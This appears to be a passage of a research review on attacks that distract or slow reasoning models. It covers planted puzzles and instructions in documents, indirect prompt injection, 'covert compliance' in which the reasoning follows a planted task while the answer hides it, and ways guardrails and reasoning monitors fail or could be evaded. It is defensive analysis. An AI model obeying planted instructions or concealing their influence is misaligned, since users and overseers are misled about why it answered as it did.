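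Scores near zero are lower than guessing would produce, since a judge that chose at random among the three possible verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or a tie) would often be right. One of the planted instructions sets a high score for the first answer and a low score for the second. A judge that always followed it would still be correct whenever the first answer was better. The near-zero results therefore suggest that the attacks usually favoured the worse answer, or that many outputs contained no valid verdict. The scoring program required exactly two scores in each output, so a judge that solved the puzzle but left out the scores would probably have been marked wrong. A developer would notice a missing verdict much more easily than a wrong one, but the reported accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

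### Does the answer reveal the distraction?

A user who sees only the final answer may be unable to tell that a planted task affected it. Zhang and colleagues divided distracted outputs into three patterns. In implicit compliance, the model goes straight to the planted task, and its reasoning doesn't mention any conflict with the real one. In overt compliance, the model acknowledges the planted instruction in both its reasoning and its answer. In covert compliance, the reasoning shows the model carrying out the planted task, but the answer reads as if it came only from the user's question.

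| Model | Implicit | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 44% | 2% | 54% |

These percentages are shares of the distracted outputs only. Claude was distracted much less often than R1, so its 30% represents far fewer cases on most tests than R1's 75%.

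Claude 4 Sonnet had to assign one of the three labels to every output. Its instructions defined covert compliance more narrowly than the paper's main text does. They required the reasoning to show awareness of the planted instruction and the answer to be neutral. Zhang and colleagues do not report having people check these labels, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

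There are simpler possible explanations for the "covert" behavior than deliberate concealment. At least one of the planted instructions also forbids the model to mention it, so a model that stays silent may just be obeying. Many of the tests also call for a short answer, such as a letter or a pair of scores, which leaves little room to mention anything else. Whatever the cause, a user who can't see the reasoning gets the same misleading answer.

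Attacks that leave no sign in the answer can also work on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI and collaborators at Meta and elsewhere, reports on a public competition in which an attack had to make an AI agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final response. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks used harmful commands rather than puzzles, so these rates don't show how often a model would fail to mention a puzzle.

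### Does reinforcement learning make distraction worse?

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training improves accuracy on clean questions but makes models easier to distract. They base this on comparing a version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, from just before the RLVR stage with one from after it.

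The column labels in their results contradict this conclusion. The table gives accuracy in percent under the labels as printed.

| Inserted puzzle | General knowledge, labelled "with RLVR" | General knowledge, labelled "without" | Maths, labelled "with RLVR" | Maths, labelled "without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.33 | 49.60 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| Arithmetic | 9.66 | 0.68 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| Coding | 5.14 | 2.92 | 31.4 | 29.0 |
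| Bracket matching | 16.96 | 4.69 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Competition maths | 6.69 | 0.80 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Logic | 6.29 | 0.90 | 13.8 | 9.6 |

If the labels are right, RLVR slightly lowered accuracy on clean questions and made the model more robust to every kind of puzzle on both tests. If they are swapped, RLVR slightly raised clean accuracy and made the model less robust in every case, as the caption and text claim.

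Ai2's results strongly favour the second reading. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on the models, gives the 7B model's maths score as 30.3% before RLVR and 32.5% after. Zhang and colleagues' table has the same two clean scores with the labels swapped, so they may have taken the clean maths scores from Ai2 instead of measuring them. If so, the clean and attacked scores come from different test set-ups, which might explain why one model scored slightly higher with a coding puzzle than without one.

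With the labels corrected, the evidence that RLVR helped on clean questions is weak. The gain is 2.2 points on maths and 0.27 on general knowledge. If the maths test had 500 problems, as elsewhere in the study, each score would have a standard error, or typical chance variation, of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 500) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 points. The difference between the two models could therefore easily be chance. The differences under attack on maths are also small, between 0.7 and 4.2 points, although they all point the same way.

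The differences on general knowledge are harder to dismiss because they range from 2.2 to 12.3 points on a test of about 3,000 questions, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR encourages a model to keep generating tokens, which also makes it persist with an irrelevant task. But the RLVR model scored below 1% with three kinds of puzzle, far below what it would get by guessing. Again, it seems more likely that the model followed the planted instruction than that it got lost in a puzzle.

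OLMo 2 7B is also a poor test of the persistence explanation, because Ai2 limited its responses to 2,048 tokens during RLVR, and reasoning models often generate many times that. The training included prompts with constraints on the answer, so it might have made the model more inclined to follow any instruction in its prompt, but Ai2 reports that the model's IFEval score fell slightly, from 73.0% to 72.3%. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 models of three other sizes in the same two stages, and comparing those would show whether the effect occurs in more than one pair of models.

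## Do stronger models and longer reasoning resist distraction better?

Stronger models and longer reasoning sometimes resist distraction better, but not reliably. Longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1 models much better at rejecting planted instructions, but it made some other models worse at ignoring irrelevant facts. In one test with instruction-like text, the larger models in a family did worse than the smaller ones.

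Greater capability and longer reasoning could each plausibly make a model more or less resistant to distraction. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that a passage is irrelevant, but also more chances to find a use for it. A stronger model may be better at recognising a planted instruction, but also better at understanding and following it.

### Planted instructions

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. For these models, more compute means longer reasoning. They did not train either model against the attacks.

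In many of the tests, the prompt contained a maths problem, a marked block of text and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker wrote the block to try to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7.

One attack filled a block of the prompt with solved problems that all ended in the kind of wrong answer the attacker wanted. It is one of the few tests of malicious demonstrations on reasoning models. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The result probably doesn't carry over to a poisoned prompt library, because developers put examples in a prompt for the model to copy and won't tell it to ignore them.

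Longer reasoning also generally helped against two stronger attacks. In one, a language model rewrote the planted text up to 25 times, using feedback from failed attempts. In the other, the attacker used gradients to optimise the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do.

In the test closest to a real distraction attack, the model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and several planted instructions to output a fixed word instead. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

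In these tests, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer. A model that used thousands of extra tokens on the planted text before rejecting it would therefore count as robust, even though an attacker who wanted to waste computation would have succeeded. Zaremba and colleagues also checked how the attacks affected the amount of reasoning. Most attacks made little difference, and some lengthened the reasoning.

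Human attackers were harder to stop than the automated attacks on maths problems. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the average barely differed among the three middle levels (15.6 to 16.8). Longer reasoning also gave little protection when an attacker reworded a harmful request until it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

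In some of the maths tests, the attack's success rate rose and then fell as the models reasoned more. With very little reasoning, the models rarely multiplied the answer by 7, apparently because they couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. With somewhat more, they could follow the pattern but did not yet reject it. A small increase in reasoning can therefore make a model easier to attack, even if a large increase makes it harder to attack.

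### Unusually long reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues set a target amount of reasoning, but the actual amount varied from case to case. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of typical length. They call this "nerd sniping", a joking term for trapping somebody with a problem they can't resist, and suggest that the models got stuck in unproductive loops.

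They warn that an attacker could deliberately cause such loops by planting instructions that use up the model's reasoning on something unrelated. In some cases, their automated attacker found this kind of distraction without being designed to.

However, the comparison does not establish that long reasoning caused the failures, because a particularly confusing prompt could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. Defenders can still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign.

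The attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack. Combined with 64 malicious examples, it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Shortening the reasoning may therefore suit an attacker who wants a wrong answer, but running up the victim's bill requires excessive reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, could also become more robust with more reasoning. But when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

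A simple calculation suggests why. If each step of the reasoning has a 1% chance of containing something the attacker wants, and the steps are independent, the chance that it appears somewhere in *n* steps is

1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

This is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. The 1% is illustrative, but the same logic applies to slowdown attacks, where the harm occurs during the reasoning and a correct final answer does not undo it.

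### Irrelevant facts and longer reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. One is a trivial counting question. The prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the prompt includes one to five distractors between the objects and the question, such as a statement about probabilities or a piece of Python code.

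In the controlled tests, they varied the length of the reasoning by asking for more or less of it. In the natural tests, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, in both kinds of test. With Python code as the distractor in the controlled tests, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with numerical distractors, perhaps partly because its reasoning was shorter. With the Python distractors, more reasoning made o3 more accurate.

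In the natural tests with five numerical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The controlled tests showed no similar fall. Harder questions can't explain the natural result, because each question had both short and long responses. But a response in which R1 had begun to treat the distractors as relevant would tend to be both longer and wrong, so the distraction may have caused the extra length.

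The controlled results are better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since the researchers changed the length themselves. But they asked for more reasoning partly with phrases such as "think harder", which may themselves have caused errors by suggesting that a trivial question contains a trick.

The reasoning traces give some idea of what goes wrong. Models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use all the information in the prompt. This is sensible in a maths exam, where most of the numbers matter, but an attacker can exploit the habit by adding irrelevant numbers.

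A question that resembles a familiar problem can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues wrote simple questions in the style of famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox. Models recognised the puzzles and tried to apply their complicated solutions. In the controlled tests, adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because they made the puzzles harder to recognise.

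In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this. Accurate examples can protect a model from distraction, although examples lowered reasoning models' accuracy in some of the tests on maths problems.

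Gema and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected longer reasoning to hurt performance. On GSM-IC, an older set of school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Longer reasoning therefore makes only some models worse at ignoring distractors, and only with some distractors.

### Material that resembles the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on eleven question sets covering document search, reasoning, alignment (such as avoiding social stereotypes) and tool use. They ran each question without a distractor, then with a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Each condition had 2,766 questions.

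The table shows how far the overall score fell relative to the clean condition. The first three columns use the average that Lee and colleagues report. The last column uses the ordinary mean of the same eleven scores.

| Model | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 20% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 35% | 26% |
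| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25% | 18% | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% | 24% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15% | 16% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 64% | 29% | 81% | 45% |

The headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is the one for the distilled Llama model. It depends heavily on the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores is

*n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*xₙ*).

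This average gives great weight to scores near zero. With hard negatives, the distilled model's score on customer-service tasks for an online shop fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and that one score pulled its average down to 6.3%. By the ordinary mean, the model lost 45% of its score, which is still a large loss but much closer to the others.

By either average, hard negatives lowered the scores of the four stronger models less than those of the three smaller ones. Among the stronger four, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest clean score and the largest drop.

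The drop in accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition maths, but from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions that require facts from several documents. Such questions give the model a reason to treat nearby text as evidence, whereas a maths problem already includes the information needed to solve it.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone can make a model misbehave. They cite BBQ, a test of social bias, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%. But their results table lists these scores under hard negatives, which are texts written to resemble the question. With random documents, Gemini fell only to 90.0% and R1 to 87.0%. Random text did more harm on some other alignment questions, but the most dramatic examples involved hard negatives.

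Lee and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each question was to its distractor. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning was not just a result of having more text to read. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models examined similar-looking passages to find out whether they were relevant, which is unnecessary for an obviously unrelated document.

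This explanation is plausible, but the analysis combined all three kinds of distractor. The most similar passages were probably mostly hard negatives and the least similar mostly random documents, so other differences between these two kinds may have contributed. The researchers also didn't vary the amount of reasoning separately, so their results link longer reasoning to lower accuracy but don't show which caused which.

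Tools such as document search made the models more accurate on clean questions but less accurate whenever there was a distractor. A wrong idea from one step could affect the next search and bring in more irrelevant material. A more capable system can therefore be easier to distract if its extra abilities give it more text to read.

### Instructions left in a document

Documents often contain notes that look like instructions, such as a request to an editor to shorten a paragraph. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DistractionIF to test whether models ignore such notes. Each test has a main task, such as translation, and a document containing three such notes. The model passes only if it completes the task, keeps the right format and follows none of the notes.

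Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. Without extended reasoning, the pass rate was 66.0% for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 37.6% for the largest, which has 235 billion.

Su and colleagues think that smaller models treat the whole document as text to process, while larger ones work out its structure and try to do what the notes request. Similarly, o1 needed some ability to follow the attacker when it multiplied answers by 7. Resistance that comes from barely understanding a note is fragile, because a better model may understand the note and follow it.

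They looked for the cause in how probable each model found different responses. For a response *X* of *N* tokens, perplexity is

PPL(*X*) = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier text)),

so a lower value means that the model finds the response more natural. They divided the perplexity of a response that follows the notes by that of a correct one. This ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the larger model saw less difference between the two.

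The ratio may overstate the change. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio tends towards 1 as a model gets better at predicting text in general. Also, the largest Qwen3 model generated the bad responses, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the correct ones. Larger Qwen3 models may have predicted the bad responses better partly because a similar model generated them.

Extended reasoning lowered the pass rate of dense Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token, at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the pass rate of all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since reasoning helped even the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion parameters. But the models may also have been trained differently, and Su and colleagues warn that they cannot separate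 the effect of architecture from that of size.

Leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally scored better, although none was fully robust. So larger models are not always more distractible. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because it generated the test documents and the reference answers.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

These results don't settle whether training a model to reason makes it more robust. Three other benchmarks compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, and their results differ.

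In the visual benchmark, reasoning training seems to have made models easier to distract. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images without changing the correct answer to the question about it. The ordinary Qwen2.5-VL model lost 6.3 points of accuracy, while five reasoning models built from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The newer Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points in its ordinary version and 4.0 in its reasoning version. GPT-5 lost 3.6.

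This is a fairer comparison than most because the models in each group share the same design. When Sun and colleagues instead blurred or otherwise degraded the images, the reasoning models held up about as well as the ordinary ones, so their weakness was specific to meaningful distractions. But some of the gaps are small, such as the difference of about 14 images between the two versions of Qwen3-VL.

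Reasoning models did better in a study of Bangla school maths. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added three kinds of irrelevant detail to the problems: quantities belonging to other people, other properties of the same objects, and events that didn't affect the answer, such as a cancelled purchase. Two small Qwen3 reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points, while most of the ordinary models lost more than 20 and one lost 41. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training than the visual comparison.

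The irrelevant details in the Bangla problems also had the unintended effect of slowing the two reasoning models, whose average output grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0. On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 2,074 tokens to 3,662. Al Nazi and colleagues capped the output at 7,168 tokens, so the models may have lost some accuracy because the cap cut their reasoning short.

On simple logic problems, some ordinary models did as well as reasoning models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* tests whether models can follow four rules while ignoring up to 128 irrelevant ones. At least six of the sixteen entries still had perfect scores with 128 irrelevant rules. Two of these were ordinary models limited to 128 tokens of output, so long reasoning wasn't necessary. The irrelevant rules used invented names that didn't appear in the four relevant rules, which probably made them easy to ignore.

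Seven of the sixteen entries, three ordinary models and four reasoning models, fell below 95% accuracy as the number of irrelevant rules grew. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored lowest, at 65%. That is 13 correct answers out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%. One of the model's wrong answers was an output with no readable answer, and the tests ran at temperature 0, below the range DeepSeek recommends for the R1 series.

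Reasoning did help when the extra statement mattered. In one test in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, an added premise contradicts a step of the chain, so the correct answer is "indeterminate". Ordinary models scored close to zero, while reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The prompt did not explain how to respond to contradictions, so some models may have noticed the problem and answered "true" anyway. Still, the result fits the expectation that reasoning helps a model notice when something is wrong.

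### Why the results differ

Much depends on whether the model has a clear rule to apply. In Zaremba and colleagues' maths tests, the prompt marked the attacker's text and included an instruction to ignore it, so the model only had to use its reasoning to follow that rule. They list the ability to separate instructions from data as a requirement that their work does not address. In the counting task, the model had no such rule. It had to decide for itself which numbers were irrelevant, and longer reasoning gave it more chances to get this wrong.

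Resistance also depends on whether the distraction is an instruction or a fact. A model can reject a planted instruction once it recognises that the user did not write it. An irrelevant fact is harder to reject on those grounds because real documents contain many true statements that are relevant. A distractor that resembles the question is even harder to reject, as hard negatives were for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

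Training may explain some of the differences between models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked prompt are similar to the model's training data. Under this hypothesis, a model that recognises those parts can use reasoning to combine them and apply its safety rules. The paper reports that extra compute consistently helped more when the starting model was more robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern.

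The results in DistractionIF fit this pattern poorly. Without reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model was much less robust than the smallest, but reasoning helped the largest and hurt the smaller dense models. However, the notes in DistractionIF are accidental and the hypothesis is about attacks, so these results may not directly contradict it.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. A model that reasons for twice as long when given a distractor but still answers correctly does well on accuracy and badly on reasoning length. The setting matters too, since o3 largely dismissed decoys placed beside self-contained tasks, while GPT-5 worked on decoys in documents it had to consult.

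### From accidental noise to a deliberate attack

Success against accidental noise is not evidence of resistance to an optimised attack. Suppose a model ignores 998 out of every 1,000 random sentences. An attacker who tries 1,000 sentences has a chance of

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

of finding at least one that works. A benchmark with one random sentence per question would show almost no loss of accuracy. The attacker can also start with text that resembles the question instead of choosing it at random.

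With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-smallest drop of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, but it was the easiest to attack of the 13 models in Gray Swan's competition. The competition used harmful commands instead of unrelated text, so a model that is good at ignoring unrelated text can still be poor at resisting harmful commands.

Claude Opus 4.5's much lower rate in the competition suggests that developers can make models harder to attack with commands, but it isn't evidence that the model would spend few tokens on a planted puzzle. DistractionIF includes newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it tests whether they follow stray notes. To find out whether a current model resists slowdown attacks, an experimenter would have to develop decoys against that model, plant them in documents it needs, and measure its accuracy and how many reasoning tokens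 it uses.

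## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No tested defence prevents both lost accuracy and slowdowns without substantial drawbacks. Training on prompts with planted puzzles restored much of the accuracy lost to attacks, but one trained model then reasoned more than five times as long as usual. Rewriting a document before the model reads it can remove a slowdown, but may also remove facts the model needs. Limiting reasoning controls the expense but can leave the user without an answer. Almost none of the tests included an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

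### Screening the text

Many applications pass incoming text through a guardrail, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested three guardrails on their general decoy template, and none flagged the attack. The three were Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, and two industrial detectors, Lakera and GA Guard. Guardrails typically check for prohibited content or strange strings of characters, and a textbook exercise contains neither. The result is more surprising for prompt-injection detectors, because the template contains an instruction to solve the puzzle first.

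Decoys got past these guardrail classifiers even though the attacker had not searched for ones that would. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers block ordinary documents, which would be the main way they harm performance when there is no attack.

They suggest a classifier could instead look for puzzles that don't fit the surrounding page. They did not build this classifier, but it would probably catch the general template. An attacker could respond by fitting the puzzle to the page, and the classifier might raise false alarms on pages where puzzles belong, such as a maths forum.

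### Filtering and paraphrasing

An application can also alter a document before the reasoning model reads it. Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on MuSR, a set of questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, with a Markov decision process as the decoy. In the filtering test, GPT-4o kept only the parts of the document relevant to the user's question. In the paraphrasing test, a language model reworded the document, which may break up a puzzle while keeping the facts.

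| Defence | Attack | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Answers that stay on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,174 | 544 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Context-agnostic | 1,520 | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Context-aware | 418 | 454 | 30% | 100% |
| Filtering | Context-agnostic | 378 | 3,034 | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-aware | 668 | 820 | 40% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-agnostic | 348 | 250 | 50% | 100% |

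With the context-aware attack, filtering brought the amount of reasoning below normal but halved accuracy. The paper's text gives the accuracy as 40%, while its table gives 30%. The table is probably right, because the text also describes the loss as roughly 50%, and 40% is the table's figure for paraphrasing.

Filtering failed completely against the context-agnostic attack. The model still used nearly six times as many reasoning tokens as normal, and every answer was wrong and about the decoy. GPT-4o may have kept the puzzle and deleted the story, since the template adds about 346 tokens to a prompt and the filtered prompts averaged 378. The template presents the puzzle as essential to the question, which can mislead a filter that is itself a language model. Kumar and colleagues nonetheless describe the filter as effective at removing their decoys, which seems true only of the context-aware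 ones.

Paraphrasing did better. It eliminated the slowdown from the general template and left accuracy only ten points below the score without an attack. The context-aware attack still lengthened reasoning by half. The paraphrased prompts were much shorter than the originals, so the paraphraser was partly summarising, and some of the lost accuracy could come from clues it left out.

These percentages come from very few answers. Most of Kumar and colleagues' small comparisons use five questions, but one answer to each can't produce scores of 30% or 50%, so this test probably had about ten answers per row. With ten, the fall from 60% to 30% is a difference of three answers, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Accuracy also rose from 60% to 100% when the decoy was added without a defence, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of the puzzle.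 The drop to 0% is harder to attribute to chance.

Kumar and colleagues designed the context-aware attack so that a filter would struggle to remove its puzzle without deleting facts. The attack therefore partly tests the filter against an attacker who has adapted to filtering, although they did not search for decoys that survive this filter. They also don't report accuracy when the filter or paraphraser processes an unaltered story. MuSR is difficult for both defences because its clues are scattered over hundreds of words. A filter would probably do less harm to a question whose answer is in one sentence. Both defences also require an extra model to process every document, even those that haven't been attacked.

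Lee and colleagues tested related methods against accidental distractors. When the distractors resembled the question, a prompt format designed to help models find information in a large collection of text raised the average score of Qwen3-4B only from 24.6 to 25.0 and that of Qwen3-30B from 41.6 to 42.2. Three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or organise the context also helped little. They often removed only some of the noise, and sometimes removed information the model needed.

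### Limiting the amount of reasoning

Some providers let developers set how much a model reasons. Kumar and colleagues ran their context-agnostic attack on o1 at three reasoning-effort settings.

| Effort setting | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 751 | 7,313 | 9.7 |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 12.6 |

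Setting reasoning effort to low cut the reasoning under attack by about a third compared with medium effort. But o1 at low effort under attack still used more than six times as many tokens as it did at medium effort with no attack. The setting affects how thoroughly the model works but doesn't stop it from starting on the decoy puzzle. These results don't include accuracy, so it is unclear whether low effort makes answers to ordinary questions less accurate.

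A hard cap gives a firmer guarantee. If a request needs *R* tokens and the cap is *B*, the provider never bills for more than

min(*R*, *B*).

If normal use is 751 tokens, a cap of 5,000 limits amplification to about 6.7 times, however well the attacker knows the defence. But if the model reaches the cap while still working on the decoy, it returns nothing, so the attack denies the user an answer instead of just delaying it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the user can also end up paying for the empty response.

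A token cap also cuts off reasoning on prompts that haven't been attacked. In Li, Huang and colleagues' tests of POT, o1 averaged 6,272 tokens on unaltered AIME 2024 problems, so a cap of 5,000 would have stopped many legitimate solutions. A developer who runs the model can avoid empty responses by forcing it to stop reasoning and answer, but if it has used its tokens on the decoy, it has to answer after little or no reasoning about the question.

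Kumar and colleagues propose setting the token budget separately for each request. If software estimates the budget from the whole prompt, an attacker can get a larger one by planting text that makes the task look difficult. They therefore suggest estimating it from the user's question alone, which the author of a web page can't change. A question about a date might get 500 tokens and a competition problem 10,000, whatever the retrieved page contains.

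They did not test this idea. The question can't always indicate how much work the document requires, so a budget based on it could be too small. In their larger tests, o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens on short encyclopedia passages and 1,300 on murder mysteries without any attack, although "Who is the most likely murderer?" looks like an easy question. The method also gives no protection when the attacker controls the question, as in POT and ExtendAttack.

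Wang and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to break the logic of questions, suggest limiting the number of tokens per user or session. This limit is better suited to stopping their attack, in which the attacker sends the prompts. It works poorly against a planted web page, because the extra tokens are counted under the accounts of ordinary users, who could then hit their limits.

*ReasoningBomb* suggests that providers store a model's internal state for prompts that have previously caused long reasoning, so the model doesn't have to process them from the start if an attacker sends them again. But with a puzzle of about 128 tokens, most of the computation happens in the reasoning that follows, so this would save little. An attacker could also vary the puzzles to avoid matching a stored prompt. The paper doesn't test how the proposal would affect attacks or ordinary users.

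### Monitoring the reasoning

When a model solves a decoy, the work appears in its reasoning even if the final answer doesn't mention it. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose using a smaller model or a set of simple rules to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation. They did not test such a monitor against their attack, and they warn that models can produce more cryptic reasoning under pressure from a prompt. A developer who uses a commercial model often can't see the reasoning, only the token count.

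Wang and colleagues suggest watching for words such as "but" and "maybe", which became more common as their attack lengthened the reasoning. A monitor could stop the model once its reasoning begins to repeat or settles on an answer. They haven't tested this either, and an attacker who knew the words could search for puzzles that cause long reasoning without them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tested a monitor called RADAR, which uses the model's attention weights rather than the words in its reasoning. These weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. RADAR sorts reasoning into four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless repetition.

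It relies on two measurements. The first is the share of attention that goes to the prompt instead of to the model's own earlier output. The second compares how attention is distributed over the words in each part. For a word *v*, let *q*ₚ(*v*) be its share of the attention on the prompt and *q*₉(*v*) its share of the attention on the generated text. The similarity is

1 − ½ × Σ |*q*ₚ(*v*) − *q*₉(*v*)|.

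Suppose two words each receive 50% of the attention in the prompt, but one receives 90% in the generated text and the other 10%. The similarity is then 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. A model stuck in a loop concentrates its attention on the words it keeps repeating, which lowers the similarity.

A small classifier combines these measurements with the length of the output so far. It runs each time the total length reaches a power of two, such as 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, which keeps the number of checks low. If it detects excessive reflection or a loop with enough confidence, RADAR shifts the attention weights back towards the pattern of normal reasoning.

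Across five models, the classifier identified the state correctly about 90% of the time on average. The correction lowered the share of outputs that ended in loops by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while "largely preserving benign performance". This is better than cutting off all long reasoning because a model can keep working on a hard but legitimate problem.

RADAR may still miss a well-made decoy, because a model that works steadily through a Markov decision process and then answers the question isn't stuck in a loop. Attention to the prompt could also look normal, since the decoy is part of the prompt. Its threat model covers inputs that cause excessive reasoning but not an attacker who searches for inputs that the classifier misses. RADAR also needs access to the attention weights while the model runs, so a provider could use it but a customer who only sends prompts could not.

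### Training on prompts with planted puzzles

Developers can instead train the model to ignore the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, whose planted puzzles had cut several models' accuracy to almost nothing, built a training set to do this. They took prompts from a public collection, Tulu 3, and inserted random kinds of puzzle at random positions. Three reasoning models answered the prompts, and a judge model separated correct, undistracted answers from the rest. The researchers dropped prompts that all three models handled well, since a model would learn little from them. After further checks by people and a language model, they had about 5,100 good answers and 1,500 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one.

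They used the good answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. If *x* is a prompt with a puzzle in it and *y*₁ the good answer, training reduces

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*).

They used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Let *y*₂ be the distracted answer, *p* the probability under the model in training and *p*₀ the probability before this stage. Training reduces

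−log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − log(*p*(*y*₂ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₂ | *x*))]),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the gap between the answers counts. DPO rewards only the gap, so a model can improve on this measure by making the bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The "clean" scores come from the untrained models, and all the other scores are under attack.

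| Test and model | Clean, untrained | Attacked, untrained | DPO only | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
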